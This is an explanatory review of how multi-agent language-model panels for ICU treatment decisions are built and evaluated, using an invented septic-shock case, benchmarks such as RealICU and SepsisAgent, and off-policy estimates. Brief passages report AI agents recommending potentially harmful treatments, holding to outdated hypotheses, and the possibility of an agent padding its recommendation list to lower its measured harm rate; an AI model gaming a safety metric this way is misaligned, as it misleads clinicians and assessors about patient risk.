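# Reliability of multi-agent language-model systems for ICU treatment decisions

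## How a panel of language models reaches an ICU treatment decision

A multi-agent language-model system puts the same question to several instances of a large language model and combines their answers into one. Each instance, called an agent, has its own instructions and often a role, such as nephrologist (kidney specialist) or pharmacist. The group of agents is called a panel. The idea comes from hospitals, where doctors from several departments meet to discuss a difficult patient. Since 2023, researchers have tried such panels on medical exam questions, on diagnosis and, less often, on treatment.

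An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It provides closer monitoring and more nursing than an ordinary ward, as well as machines and drugs that support the lungs, heart and kidneys. Evidence on language models in ICUs is limited. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, searched seven databases up to August 2025 and found 41 eligible studies. Most used existing data, and many tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Much of the evidence on panels therefore comes from other areas of medicine.

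### Why ICU treatment decisions are hard

ICU doctors make frequent, quick decisions. Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026), in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, followed five physicians in a German surgical ICU through 38 twelve-hour shifts and counted a median of 474 decisions per shift. About nine in ten were small, such as stopping a stable medication. Most of the rest were of medium weight, such as removing a breathing tube after a successful trial. Five doctors in one unit are too few to generalize to other ICUs, but a panel that takes several minutes per question could serve only a small share of such decisions.

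A critically ill patient generates a median of 1,348 data points per day, according to a Canadian count cited in *User experience study to evaluate a clinical decision support system prototype*, but the one measurement that would settle a question may be missing or hours old. The patient also changes while the doctor is thinking. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes what makes such problems complex: a patient's conditions interact, they worsen or improve at uneven speeds, and the response to treatment is hard to predict. Success is also hard to measure, because whether a patient is alive after 90 days reveals little about whether one ventilator adjustment was a good one.

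Several treatment options are often defensible. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 228 US critical care physicians read written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for each case. Without AI advice, their choices covered an average of 7.7 different combinations per case. Five sepsis experts had rated every combination beforehand, and the unaided physicians chose an optimal one in 47.1% of decisions. The researchers had selected complex cases, so routine patients would presumably produce less disagreement. In hard cases, disagreement among a panel's agents may match disagreement among doctors, and unanimity may make the decision look more settled than it is.

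### An example: septic shock

Consider an invented case. A 58-year-old woman with pneumonia is in septic shock, a state in which sepsis lowers the blood pressure so far that her organs receive too little blood. She has already had 30 milliliters of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight. She is on norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and the nurses have raised the dose twice in the past hour. Her mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) is still only 58 mm Hg, and her lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is high. She also has mild heart failure, and nobody has checked whether her heart would pump more blood if she had more fluid. Her doctor has three options:

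- A: add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different receptor from norepinephrine.
- B: raise norepinephrine alone, which takes no new drug but increases the risk of irregular heart rhythms and of poor blood flow to the fingers, toes and gut.
- C: give more fluid, which helps if the heart can pump the extra volume and otherwise collects in the lungs and other tissues.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the international guideline on sepsis, favors A. It recommends an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg and suggests adding vasopressin for adults whose norepinephrine dose is escalating, with moderate certainty of evidence. According to ICU Management & Practice (2026), the reason is to reduce exposure to catecholamines, the drug class that includes norepinephrine. However, "suggest" is the weaker of the guideline's two grades of advice, and the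 recommendation doesn't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin. A doctor might reasonably choose B for the few minutes it takes to prepare vasopressin.

The record lacks a test result needed to judge option C. For patients who still have poor blood flow after the first 30 milliliters per kilogram of fluid, the Campaign suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to fluid, depending on the patient, and lists heart failure among the factors to weigh. It also suggests using dynamic measures to guide fluid, such as the response to raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart. If this woman's heart output rose clearly during that test, C would be a reasonable choice. A is closest to the guideline, but a scoring scheme that counts B and C simply as errors would be too crude.

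It is disputed whether a language model should advise on this decision at all. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort ICU uses by how much harm an error could do and whether staff could reverse it. They place adjusting blood-pressure drugs in the highest of three risk tiers and consider uses in that tier inappropriate outside governed research or controlled pilots. They based the tiers on the consensus of six authors, not on trials, but they sensibly put the burden of proof, by default, on whoever wants to use the panel.

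### From patient record to recommendation

Published panels differ in detail, and many leave out a step or two. The steps below are for a full version, in which five agents decide how to treat the patient described above.

1. The patient record goes in. Software collects notes, laboratory results, vital signs and drug doses up to the present moment. An entry may be missing, out of date or in the wrong unit.

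2. A model condenses the record into a summary. If the summary omits the heart failure, all five agents share the same blind spot. Early impressions can also outlive the facts. The tests in *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark built from the hospital records in the public database MIMIC-IV, showed language-model agents holding to their first reading of a patient despite later evidence against it.

3. The system assigns roles. Either the designers fix them in advance or a recruiting agent picks them for each case: here, say, an intensivist, a cardiologist, a nephrologist, an infectious-disease specialist and a pharmacist. A role is only an instruction in the prompt and adds no medical knowledge. Recruitment can also be erratic: in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025), where teams of five debated which conditions a clinical note described, 47 different specialist roles turned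 up in the debates on sepsis.

4. Each agent analyzes the case without seeing the other analyses. Five copies of one model, reading one summary, can make the same mistake for the same reason.

5. The agents cast initial votes. A ballot is valid if software can read it and it names exactly one permitted option. An agent that answers "add vasopressin and give 500 milliliters of fluid" may have a sensible plan, but its ballot is invalid.

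6. The agents discuss, or a model merges their analyses into a shared report. An agent with the right answer may drop it under pressure from the others. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, warn of cascading errors, in which one agent's early invention spreads through the group.

7. The agents cast final votes. Agreement at this stage can look like independent confirmation, although the agents have by now read one another's reasoning.

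8. A decision rule turns the ballots into one recommendation. Suppose the initial votes were two for A, one for B, one for C and one invalid. Option A has a plurality, the most ballots of any option, but not a majority, which takes three of the five agents. Under a majority rule that is a vote failure: the panel has no recommendation. If the final votes are three for A, one for B and one for C, the rule yields A. A badly chosen rule can leave the doctor without an answer or manufacture one from a near-tie.

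9. The doctor sees the recommendation. "Add vasopressin" looks the same on a screen whether the vote was five to none or three to two, and the patient's blood pressure may have moved since the record went in.

Some systems change how agents vote. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), which deals with diagnosis from MIMIC-IV notes and not with treatment, agents may abstain when a case is ambiguous. Depending on the pattern of votes, the system then accepts a consensus, uses a fallback, or sends a contested diagnosis to an arbitration step that weighs the evidence. Abstention would be useful in the septic-shock case, where a cardiologist agent could decline to vote on fluid until somebody has done the leg-raise test. If the agent had to choose, its uncertain vote would count as much as any other.

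### Three designs

Panels differ most in where the variety among their answers comes from.

In the simplest design, called self-consistency, one model answers the same prompt several times and the system uses the most common answer. This requires no roles or discussion. The answers vary because a language model draws each word partly at random. In a recent example, *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, GPT-5.4 answered each of 30 cancer cases in three separate sessions on different days, and the majority answer counted as its recommendation. Repeating the prompt filters out random errors but not errors the model makes every time.

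In a second design, which goes back to two systems from 2023 and 2024, language-model agents play specialists who discuss the case. Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) developed the first system, *MedAgents*, to draw more medical knowledge out of a model without training it further. The 2024 workshop version of *MedAgents* sets out five steps: gather experts, have each propose an analysis, summarize the analyses in a report, discuss until the experts reach consensus, and decide. The method was tested on nine sets of questions with known answers, mainly from medical exams and research abstracts. These tests did not cover managing a patient whose condition changes.

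*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the amount of discussion to the case. A moderator agent first rates the question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single primary-care agent handles low-complexity questions. For moderate ones, a recruiter agent assembles a multidisciplinary team, which talks for a limited number of rounds. If the team disagrees, the moderator reviews the conversation and gives each agent feedback. High-complexity questions pass through a series of teams, each of which writes a report for the next. A separate decision-maker agent then writes the final answer from the conversation or the reports. Unlike a vote count, this step can in principle overrule the agents on the teams.

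MDAgents scored highest on seven of ten medical benchmarks. The tests on nine of the ten used versions of GPT-4. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, MDAgents scored 88.7%, compared with 83.9% for the best single-agent method. Each benchmark was tested with 50 questions, so one question equals two percentage points and the MedQA lead is two or three questions. None of the ten benchmarks consists of ICU treatment decisions.

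More discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. In further experiments, *MDAgents* (2024) reported 71.6% accuracy on text questions when every question went through the moderate route, 65.8% when every question went through the most elaborate route, and 81.2% when the moderator chose the route. Accuracy peaked with three agents. Adding both a moderator review and a search of medical literature to the discussion raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 80.3%.

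Time matters more in an ICU than on an exam. The three routes took on average 15, 96 and 226 seconds per question. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. Today's models run at different speeds, but multi-agent systems still process 15 to 50 times as much text as a single model, according to Spieser and colleagues.

The third design uses different models on the panel, in the hope that models trained differently will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues list three earlier methods, ReConcile, AutoGen and DyLAN, under the heading "multi-model". But their experiments used GPT-4 for every agent in these methods, so the scores compare ways of organizing a conversation and don't show whether mixing models helps.

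Later work uses the same designs with newer models. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* describes specialist agents running on GPT-5 that discuss a surgical patient for up to 17 rounds. The agents failed to agree in only 2 of 230 cases. Stronger models may weaken the case for a panel. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* reports that its system's advantage shrinks when the underlying model already does well with other prompting methods.

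### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy, reliability and safety are different properties of a panel, and a single score does not measure all three. Accuracy is the share of cases the panel gets right, judged against a set of reference answers. Reliability is whether the panel gives a usable answer, and whether it gives the same answer when given the same record again. Safety concerns what happens to the patient. A panel that recommended more fluid for everyone in septic shock would be perfectly consistent and sometimes right, but dangerous.

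A model can be more accurate than others without being more reliable. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* compared several models' treatment decisions with those of a hospital heart team, a group of heart specialists who choose between procedures. It reports that some models, including GPT-3.5, gave no definite recommendation in up to 54% of cases. When the models received unprocessed patient data, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the team more than any other model did, though only weakly (kappa 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet its answers were also among the most variable from run to run. These models are old, and the percentages should not carry over to current ones, but accuracy and reliability can differ in a model of any age.

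An agent can also be more accurate without being safer. In the *RealICU* tests, some agents recommended more of the actions that physicians judged appropriate in hindsight, but up to 47.3% of those agents' recommendations were potentially harmful. A score that only rewards an agent for including the right action doesn't measure the harm from its other recommendations. If an agent recommended vasopressin and two liters of fluid for the woman in septic shock, it would get credit for vasopressin, the answer closest to the guideline, even though the fluid might build up in her lungs.

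The physician decides whether to follow the system's advice. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with a system trained on MIMIC-IV, which was not a language model. Physicians who always followed its single recommended treatment would have chosen optimally in 31.8% of decisions. Those who saw the recommendation chose optimally in 56.3%, often by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one when the advice was poor. Unaided physicians chose optimally in 47.1%, but the difference between the aided and unaided groups was not statistically significant. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions with advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and this increase was not detectably smaller when the recommendation was bad.

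## Choosing the decisions to test and the answers to score against

A panel's score depends on which decisions it faces and where the correct answers come from. The assessor should settle both before the first run, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the standard that makes the system look best.

### Setting the question

Designing the test starts with a written statement of the intended use that specifies which patients the advice covers, which decision it informs, who reads it and when. For example, "for adults in septic shock whose norepinephrine dose is rising, advise the ICU doctor on treatment for the next hour" is specific enough to test, whereas "help with septic shock" is not. This wording determines which cases belong in the test and prevents people from citing the result to support a different use, such as choosing antibiotics.

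The permitted options also need to be specific enough to distinguish the treatments a panel is choosing between. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, a single language-model agent that recommends fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. It chooses from a grid of 25 options, which combine five dose levels of fluid with five of blood-pressure drugs. The researchers converted every blood-pressure drug, including vasopressin, into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. For the woman in septic shock described earlier, adding vasopressin (option A) and raising norepinephrine (option B) could therefore count as the same option, so a panel choosing between A and B needs a finer list. The grid also has no option for raising her legs and measuring the response first, which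 may be the best advice.

The time horizon should match the pace of the decision. *RealICU* uses 30-minute windows because recorded actions came 22.3 minutes apart on average, and it asks for actions likely to help within an hour. SepsisAgent works in four-hour steps, which is slow for a patient whose nurses have raised a drug's dose twice in the past hour. Four-hour steps are conventional in reinforcement learning for sepsis, where software learns a treatment policy from the outcomes of past treatment. Sun and Tang compared several step lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and got the best overall results with one and two hours.

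The assessor also has to decide where to cut off the record shown to the panel. If the cut-off is too late, the record may already contain the decision being tested, such as an order for vasopressin. To prevent this, the *RealICU* team removed the current window's recorded actions before asking for recommendations. Tests of sepsis-prediction models have a similar problem. Smith, in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, reports on a University of Michigan study of these models, which can appear to perform well on data from after clinicians already suspect sepsis, when a warning is of little use.

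A formal disease definition may also put the decision at the wrong time. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centers read case descriptions and said when they would have started treatment. Those times differed from the onset time under the standard definition of sepsis.

### Four reference standards

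Suppose the woman's doctor raised norepinephrine, and an ultrasound the next morning showed that her heart could have pumped more fluid. The four common reference standards could then support different answers.

| Reference standard | Answer it favors here | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded clinician action | B, because her doctor chose it | Agreement with actual practice | Errors in the record, and good options nobody tried |
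| Guideline concordance | A | Following published advice | Facts about the patient that the guideline doesn't cover |
| Expert judgment with hindsight | Possibly C | Choices that look right once the whole course is known | Whether anyone could have known at the time |
| Estimated patient outcome | Whichever option did best in similar patients | Better survival or recovery, if the estimate is sound | Differences between patients that nobody recorded |

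### Recorded clinician action

Recorded actions are the easiest standard to obtain, because the database already contains them. In *RealICU*, senior ICU physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded actions with access to data from the patient's whole stay. They rated 72.45% as best practice, 22.36% as acceptable and 5.19%, about 114 actions, as potentially harmful. One in ten of the half-hour windows they reviewed contained at least one potentially harmful action. A panel scored against the record would get 100% by copying every action, including the potentially harmful ones.

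The harmful 5% of recorded actions may be a smaller problem than the acceptable treatments the record leaves out. About 95% of the recorded actions were at least acceptable, so agreement with the record is a fair sign that an answer is tolerable. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is bad, because doctors often choose different treatments for the same hard case, as they did in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, and a hospital record contains only one of them.

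Some recorded actions also come from comfort care, in which doctors stop treatments for a dying patient that they would continue in someone they expected to recover. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that sepsis systems can learn to copy this withdrawal of treatment, and that standard measures of imitation don't detect it. An assessor who scores against recorded actions should at least separate out the patients in comfort care.

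### Guideline concordance

A guideline is explicit and public, so two assessors should usually agree on whether an answer follows it, but an answer that follows it may not suit the patient. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, tested this on a common ICU decision. A patient who is struggling to breathe but doesn't yet need a breathing tube can receive high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, in which a machine pushes air through a mask. One model estimated which treatment was more likely to keep the patient off a breathing tube. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked that choice against two guidelines and made the final recommendation.

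Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases. The recommendation followed the guidelines in 19 of them (95%), but the physicians as a group agreed with it in only 13 (65%). Individually, they agreed with 17, 14 and 15 recommendations. They also found errors or omissions in the explanations and judged that the errors in two cases could cause severe harm or death.

Some of the disagreement arose because the model had missed reasons to avoid mask ventilation, such as vomiting blood, confusion or failure of the right side of the heart. The researchers had left these checks to the doctor at the bedside because the electronic record often lacks the information. In other cases either treatment was defensible, and the physicians didn't all favor the same one.

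With only 20 cases, 13 of them agreements, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The researchers also chose challenging cases and included some in which the two models disagreed, so the figures don't describe ordinary patients. They do show that a specialist may reject an answer that satisfies a guideline.

Comparing the same system's choices with recorded practice produces a third score. Across 964 ICU encounters in which the system preferred one of the two treatments, doctors had given the preferred one in 462, or 48%. Most of the mismatch involved mask ventilation, which the system preferred in 759 encounters and doctors had used in 274 of those. The 20 reviewed cases aren't representative of the 964, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, someone could truthfully describe this system as 95% concordant or as matching doctors less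 than half the time, depending on the cases and reference answers used.

### Expert judgment with hindsight

*RealICU* (May 2026) replaces the recorded action with the judgment of physicians who know how the case turned out. Its researchers took 94 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, each from a different patient, and sampled about ten half-hour windows from each. Four in five of these windows came from busy periods, so the scores say more about active treatment than about quiet nights. At least two of five senior ICU physicians labeled each window independently. The final set has 930 windows and covers four tasks:

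- Patient status: is the patient improving, stable or deteriorating?
- Acute problems: which conditions need active management now?
- Recommended actions: what is likely to help within the next hour?
- Red flags: which actions would be dangerous for this patient?

The tested agents perform the first three tasks using only the data available at that point in the stay. The red flags are a safety check on the actions the agents recommend.

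The physicians agreed closely. Their agreement scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.985 for status, 0.980 for problems, 0.916 for red flags and 0.826 for recommended actions. But for recommended actions they mainly graded what doctors had already done and added anything missing, which is easier to agree on than a free choice of treatment. The researchers also discarded labels on which the physicians disagreed, including 13% of the red flags. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the contested decisions on which a panel's advice might matter most.

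To cover more of each stay, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 11,862 windows, again with hindsight. Its labels matched the physicians' well, with F1 scores of at least 0.895. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the physicians' labels it found.) Some of the tested agents ran on the same model, so the larger set may favor them.

#### The harmful recommendation rate

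*RealICU* measures safety with the harmful recommendation rate (HRR). An agent makes up to five recommendations per window. For each stay, the assessor divides the number that match a red flag by the total number, and then averages over all stays:

HRR = (1 / number of stays) × sum over stays of (flagged recommendations / all recommendations)

The HRR formula gives every patient equal weight, however long the stay. For example, suppose an agent makes 20 recommendations over four windows in one stay, and 2 match a red flag, a rate of 10%. In a second stay, it makes 5 recommendations in one window, and 2 match, a rate of 40%. The HRR is the average of the two rates, (10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%. Pooling the recommendations would instead give 4 out of 25, or 16%.

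An agent can lower its HRR by padding its list. Suppose it recommends vasopressin and two liters of fluid for the woman in septic shock, and physicians have flagged the fluid. Its rate for her is 50%. If it also suggests repeating the lactate test, measuring urine output and watching her heart rhythm, the rate drops to 20%, although the fluid is just as dangerous. A panel that names a single option can't gain this way: with one decision per patient, its HRR is simply the share of its answers that are harmful. The formula also ignores severity, so assessors should report the most dangerous errors separately. (How many cases it takes to find rare harms is a question for the safety case.)

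#### Finding more good actions and more harmful ones

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, which are all older than the strongest models of late 2026. They ran each model in four setups. In the first three, they gave it the full history, the current window alone, or five earlier windows retrieved for their relevance. In the fourth, the model worked inside a system called ICU-Evo, which keeps a structured memory containing recent measurements, trends, a log of critical events, a running summary and a set of hypotheses about the patient. A rule-based program and two language-model agents update the memory, and a further model call makes the recommendations. ICU-Evo is not a panel in the sense used here, because its agents divide up the work and don't vote.

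With GPT-5.4, at least one of ICU-Evo's top five recommendations matched a physician-endorsed one in 67.6% of windows (a Hit@5 of 0.676), compared with 48.0% for retrieval. But the reported HRR also rose, from 23.4% with retrieval to 47.3% with ICU-Evo. The researchers call this a trade-off between recall (how many of the right actions an agent finds) and safety. They found that agents tend to recognize part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard set of treatments before ruling out reasons against it. The largest group of flagged cases, 135 of 394, concerned blood-pressure drugs and circulation.

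The 47.3% doesn't fit the paper's other results. For the same setup, the paper reports HRRs of 10.4% to 18.2% in the five largest disease groups, which make up 77 of the 94 stays. Even if every recommendation for the other 17 patients had been harmful, the overall rate would be only about 30%. On the larger, machine-labeled set, ICU-Evo with GPT-5.4 had a higher Hit@5 than retrieval and a slightly lower HRR (9.0% versus 9.6%). The trade-off did appear there with Qwen3-235B, whose HRR rose from 22.5% to 29.2%, and faintly with Gemini. Until the researchers reconcile these numbers, 47.3% isn't a usable estimate of how often such agents give harmful advice, though rates of 10% to 18% would still be alarming in a system that advises on blood-pressure drugs.

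The agents also did poorly on patient status. The best agent was right on 45.9% of windows, while always answering "stable" would have been right on 63.0%, the share the physicians labeled "stable".

#### Holding on to an early interpretation

One case shows how an early reading of a patient can lead to dangerous advice. A 55-year-old woman with bleeding around the brain had repeated surges of pressure inside her skull. ICU-Evo stored a hypothesis that she would need aggressive treatment ahead of further surges, including concentrated solutions that draw water out of the brain. By the eighth day her blood sodium was dangerously high and the physicians had flagged further routine use of those solutions, but the agent still recommended them. Its memory of trends contained nothing about sodium that might have counted against the old plan.

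The statistical evidence for anchoring is weaker. When the researchers removed the stored hypotheses from ICU-Evo running on Qwen3-235B, Hit@5 for recommended actions rose from 0.526 to 0.601, which suggests that the hypotheses had been misleading the model. But the HRR also rose, from 11.7% to 14.1%. The researchers ran each setup only once, so part of either change could be variation between runs. A practical way to test a panel for anchoring is to give it the same patient at several points in the stay, including one where new evidence contradicts the first diagnosis.

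#### What hindsight can get wrong

Answers written with hindsight can mark a reasonable decision as wrong because the patient later did badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled patient status with an F1 of 0.987 when it saw the whole stay, but scored 0.365 as an ICU-Evo agent working in real time. *RealICU* concludes that agents have the medical knowledge but fail to integrate evidence as it arrives. That is plausible, but part of the gap may come from facts that nobody had at the time. Testing physicians on the same partial data would help separate the two explanations, but *RealICU* doesn't do this.

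Matching free text also introduces errors. *RealICU* counts two phrases as the same action if a language model represents them as similar enough. In one case, the physicians warned against raising a patient's blood oxygen above 95% and wanted extra oxygen given only if it fell below 85% or she had symptoms. The agent recommended keeping it at 88% to 92% and avoiding too much oxygen. The software counted this as a red flag, although the advice respects the 95% limit and conflicts only with the physicians' conditions for giving extra oxygen.

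If a panel chooses from a fixed list of options, physicians can grade every option for every case as preferred, acceptable or harmful, and scoring doesn't need text matching. They can grade first from the data available at the time and then with hindsight. For the woman in septic shock, they might grade A as preferred, B as acceptable for a few minutes and C as harmful unless a leg-raise test supports it. Grading every option takes more work than copying the record, but it gives credit for sound alternatives and distinguishes harmless disagreements from dangerous ones.

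### Estimating patient outcomes from old records

The most important question is whether patients would do better if doctors followed the panel's advice. Old records can't show this directly, because each patient received only one course of treatment. One simple approach is to compare patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have recommended with patients whose doctors did something else. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the system recommended high-flow oxygen in 205 encounters. Of the 188 patients who received it, 24% later needed a breathing tube, compared with 9 of the 17 (53%) who received mask ventilation instead. But 17 patients is a very small group, and doctors may have chosen the mask because those patients looked sicker. The researchers therefore treat such differences as associations, not effects of the treatment.

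Off-policy evaluation is a more elaborate way to estimate, from old records, how a different treatment policy would have done. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. At each decision, the assessor divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiplying these ratios over the whole stay gives the patient's weight, w. If G is a score for how well the patient did, one common estimate of the policy's value, called weighted importance sampling, is

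value = sum of (w × G) / sum of w

Suppose two patients are scored +15 for survival and −15 for death, the values Wu and colleagues used to train SepsisAgent. The first patient survived, and the new policy was twice as likely as the doctors to choose her treatment, so w = 2. The second died, and the policy was half as likely as the doctors to choose the treatment given, so w = 0.5. The weighted estimate is (2 × 15 + 0.5 × (−15)) / 2.5 = 9, compared with an unweighted average of 0.

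A patient's weight can become very large because it is the product of the ratios at each decision step. Patients in the SepsisAgent data had nearly 12 steps on average. If the ratio is 2 at each of 12 steps, the patient's weight is 4,096, and a handful of such patients can determine the result. If the policy would never have given the recorded treatment at some step, the weight is zero and the patient drops out. The method also needs a probability for each option, so if a panel names just one option, the assessor would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs or assume them.

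#### SepsisAgent

SepsisAgent proposes several treatments, uses a separate model trained on past patients to predict how each would change the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and then chooses a treatment. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 725 patient histories, using three off-policy estimates. SepsisAgent scored 10.01, 11.14 and 23.40, while the doctors' recorded decisions scored 5.06, 5.27 and 10.82. SepsisAgent scored highest on two of the estimates, and an earlier reinforcement-learning system scored highest on the third.

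These scores are hard to accept as evidence of better care. Qwen3-4B, the small general-purpose model the researchers built SepsisAgent from, also beat the doctors on all three estimates before the special training. Yet it met the study's guideline rules in only 78% of decisions, compared with 95% for the doctors, and recommended extreme overdoses about 11 times as often as they did. A flaw in the estimates is far more likely than a small model without special training treating sepsis better than ICU doctors while breaking more safety rules.

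The three estimates can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash access to the patient simulator without further training, one estimate rose from 9.09 to 10.01 and another fell from 8.17 to 4.05. An assessor who reported only one of these estimates could present the simulator as either a help or a serious hindrance.

Wu and colleagues added safety rules that they did not use in training. They counted an extreme underdose when the mean arterial pressure was below 55 mm Hg and the agent recommended no blood-pressure drug and little or no fluid. An extreme overdose was a high drug dose at a pressure above 95. By these rules, 0.08% of SepsisAgent's decisions were extreme underdoses and 0.14% were extreme overdoses, compared with 0.35% and 0.19% for the doctors. The rules catch only gross errors. No recommendation for the woman in septic shock, however bad, could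 break either rule, because her pressure is 58.

#### When the record puts cause and effect in the wrong order

Another problem arises earlier, when researchers turn a continuous record into a table, because one row can combine measurements from before and after a decision. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 mm Hg from 8:00 to 10:00. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 10:00, and the pressure is 75 until noon. A row covering 8:00 to noon then contains an average pressure of 65 and a dose of norepinephrine. The doctor acted at a pressure of 55, but the row makes it look like 65 because the average includes the drug's effect.

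*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), cited in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), examines this misalignment in sepsis-treatment models. Shifting treatments by one step corrects it by pairing each row of measurements with the treatment that followed. Without the shift, a model can learn from measurements that its own recommendation is supposed to influence, and an evaluation on the same table repeats the mistake. Wu and colleagues also summarize measurements and treatments in four-hour steps, using the average blood pressure and the highest drug dose. Anyone relying on SepsisAgent's estimates should therefore first check how the researchers paired measurements with treatments.

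Forcing decisions into a regular schedule can cause problems even when the order is right. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested this in a navigation task and a diabetes simulator, not on ICU patients. Models trained on a fixed schedule adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. *The impact of temporal resampling* points out that retrospective evaluation on data with the same fixed schedule couldn't reveal this weakness, and falsely good results could lead to a premature clinical trial.

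For now, off-policy evaluation can help researchers decide which policies to study further, but it is too fragile to be the main reference standard for a panel. Physicians' grades of each option are a better basis for the main score, with guideline concordance reported alongside them and recorded actions used to find cases to re-examine.

### Scoring more than the chosen treatment

A panel can choose a good treatment and still explain it badly, omit a necessary precaution or sound more certain than it should. In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for assessing such qualities in ICUs and sought agreement on its content from experts in several countries. Such a consensus is a defensible starting point for a scoring sheet, and makes it harder for a developer to score only the qualities in which a product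 does well. It doesn't establish that systems with higher scores lead to better outcomes for patients.

Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) used a multi-part scoring sheet in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*. Intensive care specialists at a Swiss university hospital wrote 200 clinical questions, and Meditron-3, an open medical model with 70 billion parameters, answered each one twice. Eight experts chose the better answer and rated it from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions. These included guideline alignment, harmlessness, completeness, awareness of context, the confidence the model expressed and the rater's own confidence.

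The model scored highest on communication and clarity (4.10) and lowest on relevance and completeness (3.06). Guideline alignment scored 3.33. Someone judging overall quality could easily miss this gap, because a clear, well-written answer can leave out something important. For a treatment panel, completeness might mean stating the dose, the reason to stop and the test that should come first.

The experts agreed only modestly on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa 0.30). Agreement was much higher in *RealICU*, but the tasks were different. These experts were choosing between two answers from the same model, which may have been about equally good. Answers scored higher on every dimension when the experts agreed more on the question. An assessor should therefore keep each physician's ratings and report results separately for cases where the physicians agreed and where they didn't. If a multi-agent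 panel does well only on the cases where they agreed, its average score will overstate how much it can help with the decisions that doctors find hard.

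## Counting the cases in which the panel reaches no valid majority

Assessors can score a panel against reference answers only when it makes a recommendation. When the panel reaches no valid majority, it either leaves the doctor without an answer or produces one another way, such as by letting one agent decide. Assessors should count these cases before calculating accuracy, because a panel can look accurate simply by reaching no majority on the hard cases.

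### Why votes fail

In the earlier example of the woman in septic shock, five agents choose between adding vasopressin (A), raising norepinephrine alone (B) and giving more fluid (C). A majority requires three votes for the same option. The panel can fail to reach a valid majority for several reasons, which leave different traces in the system's logs.

| Cause | Example | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
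| Missing or unreadable ballot | An agent's answer breaks off before it names an option | Empty vote field, an error message, or text that ends at the length limit |
| Option outside the permitted list | "Add vasopressin and give 500 milliliters of fluid" | A readable answer that matches no single permitted option |
| Tie | Two for A, two for B, one for C | Two or more options share the highest count |
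| Plurality short of a majority | Two for A, one for B, one for C, one invalid | One option leads with fewer than three ballots |
| Round or time limit | The agents are still split after the last round, or one hasn't answered in time | Round counter at its maximum, or a time stamp past the cut-off |

Missing and unreadable ballots are often engineering faults, but sometimes an agent doesn't commit to an answer. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, some models didn't commit in up to 54% of cases. Missing votes can also be rare. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) found no readable vote in fewer than 0.4% of initial analyses and 1.9% of revised ones on medical exam questions, and counted the missing votes as dissent. The logs should keep each agent's full text as well as the extracted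 vote, so that anyone checking later can tell whether the agent failed to answer or the software failed to read the answer.

A fixed answer format makes it easy to detect an option outside the list. SepsisAgent, the system built by Wu and colleagues, submits its decision through a software function that requires one whole number for blood-pressure drugs and another for fluid. The highest fluid level is 4, so a program can immediately reject a 6. But a rejected vote may still be medically sound. If three of the five agents ask for a leg-raise test before choosing, the fault is in the list of options, which doesn't include the test.

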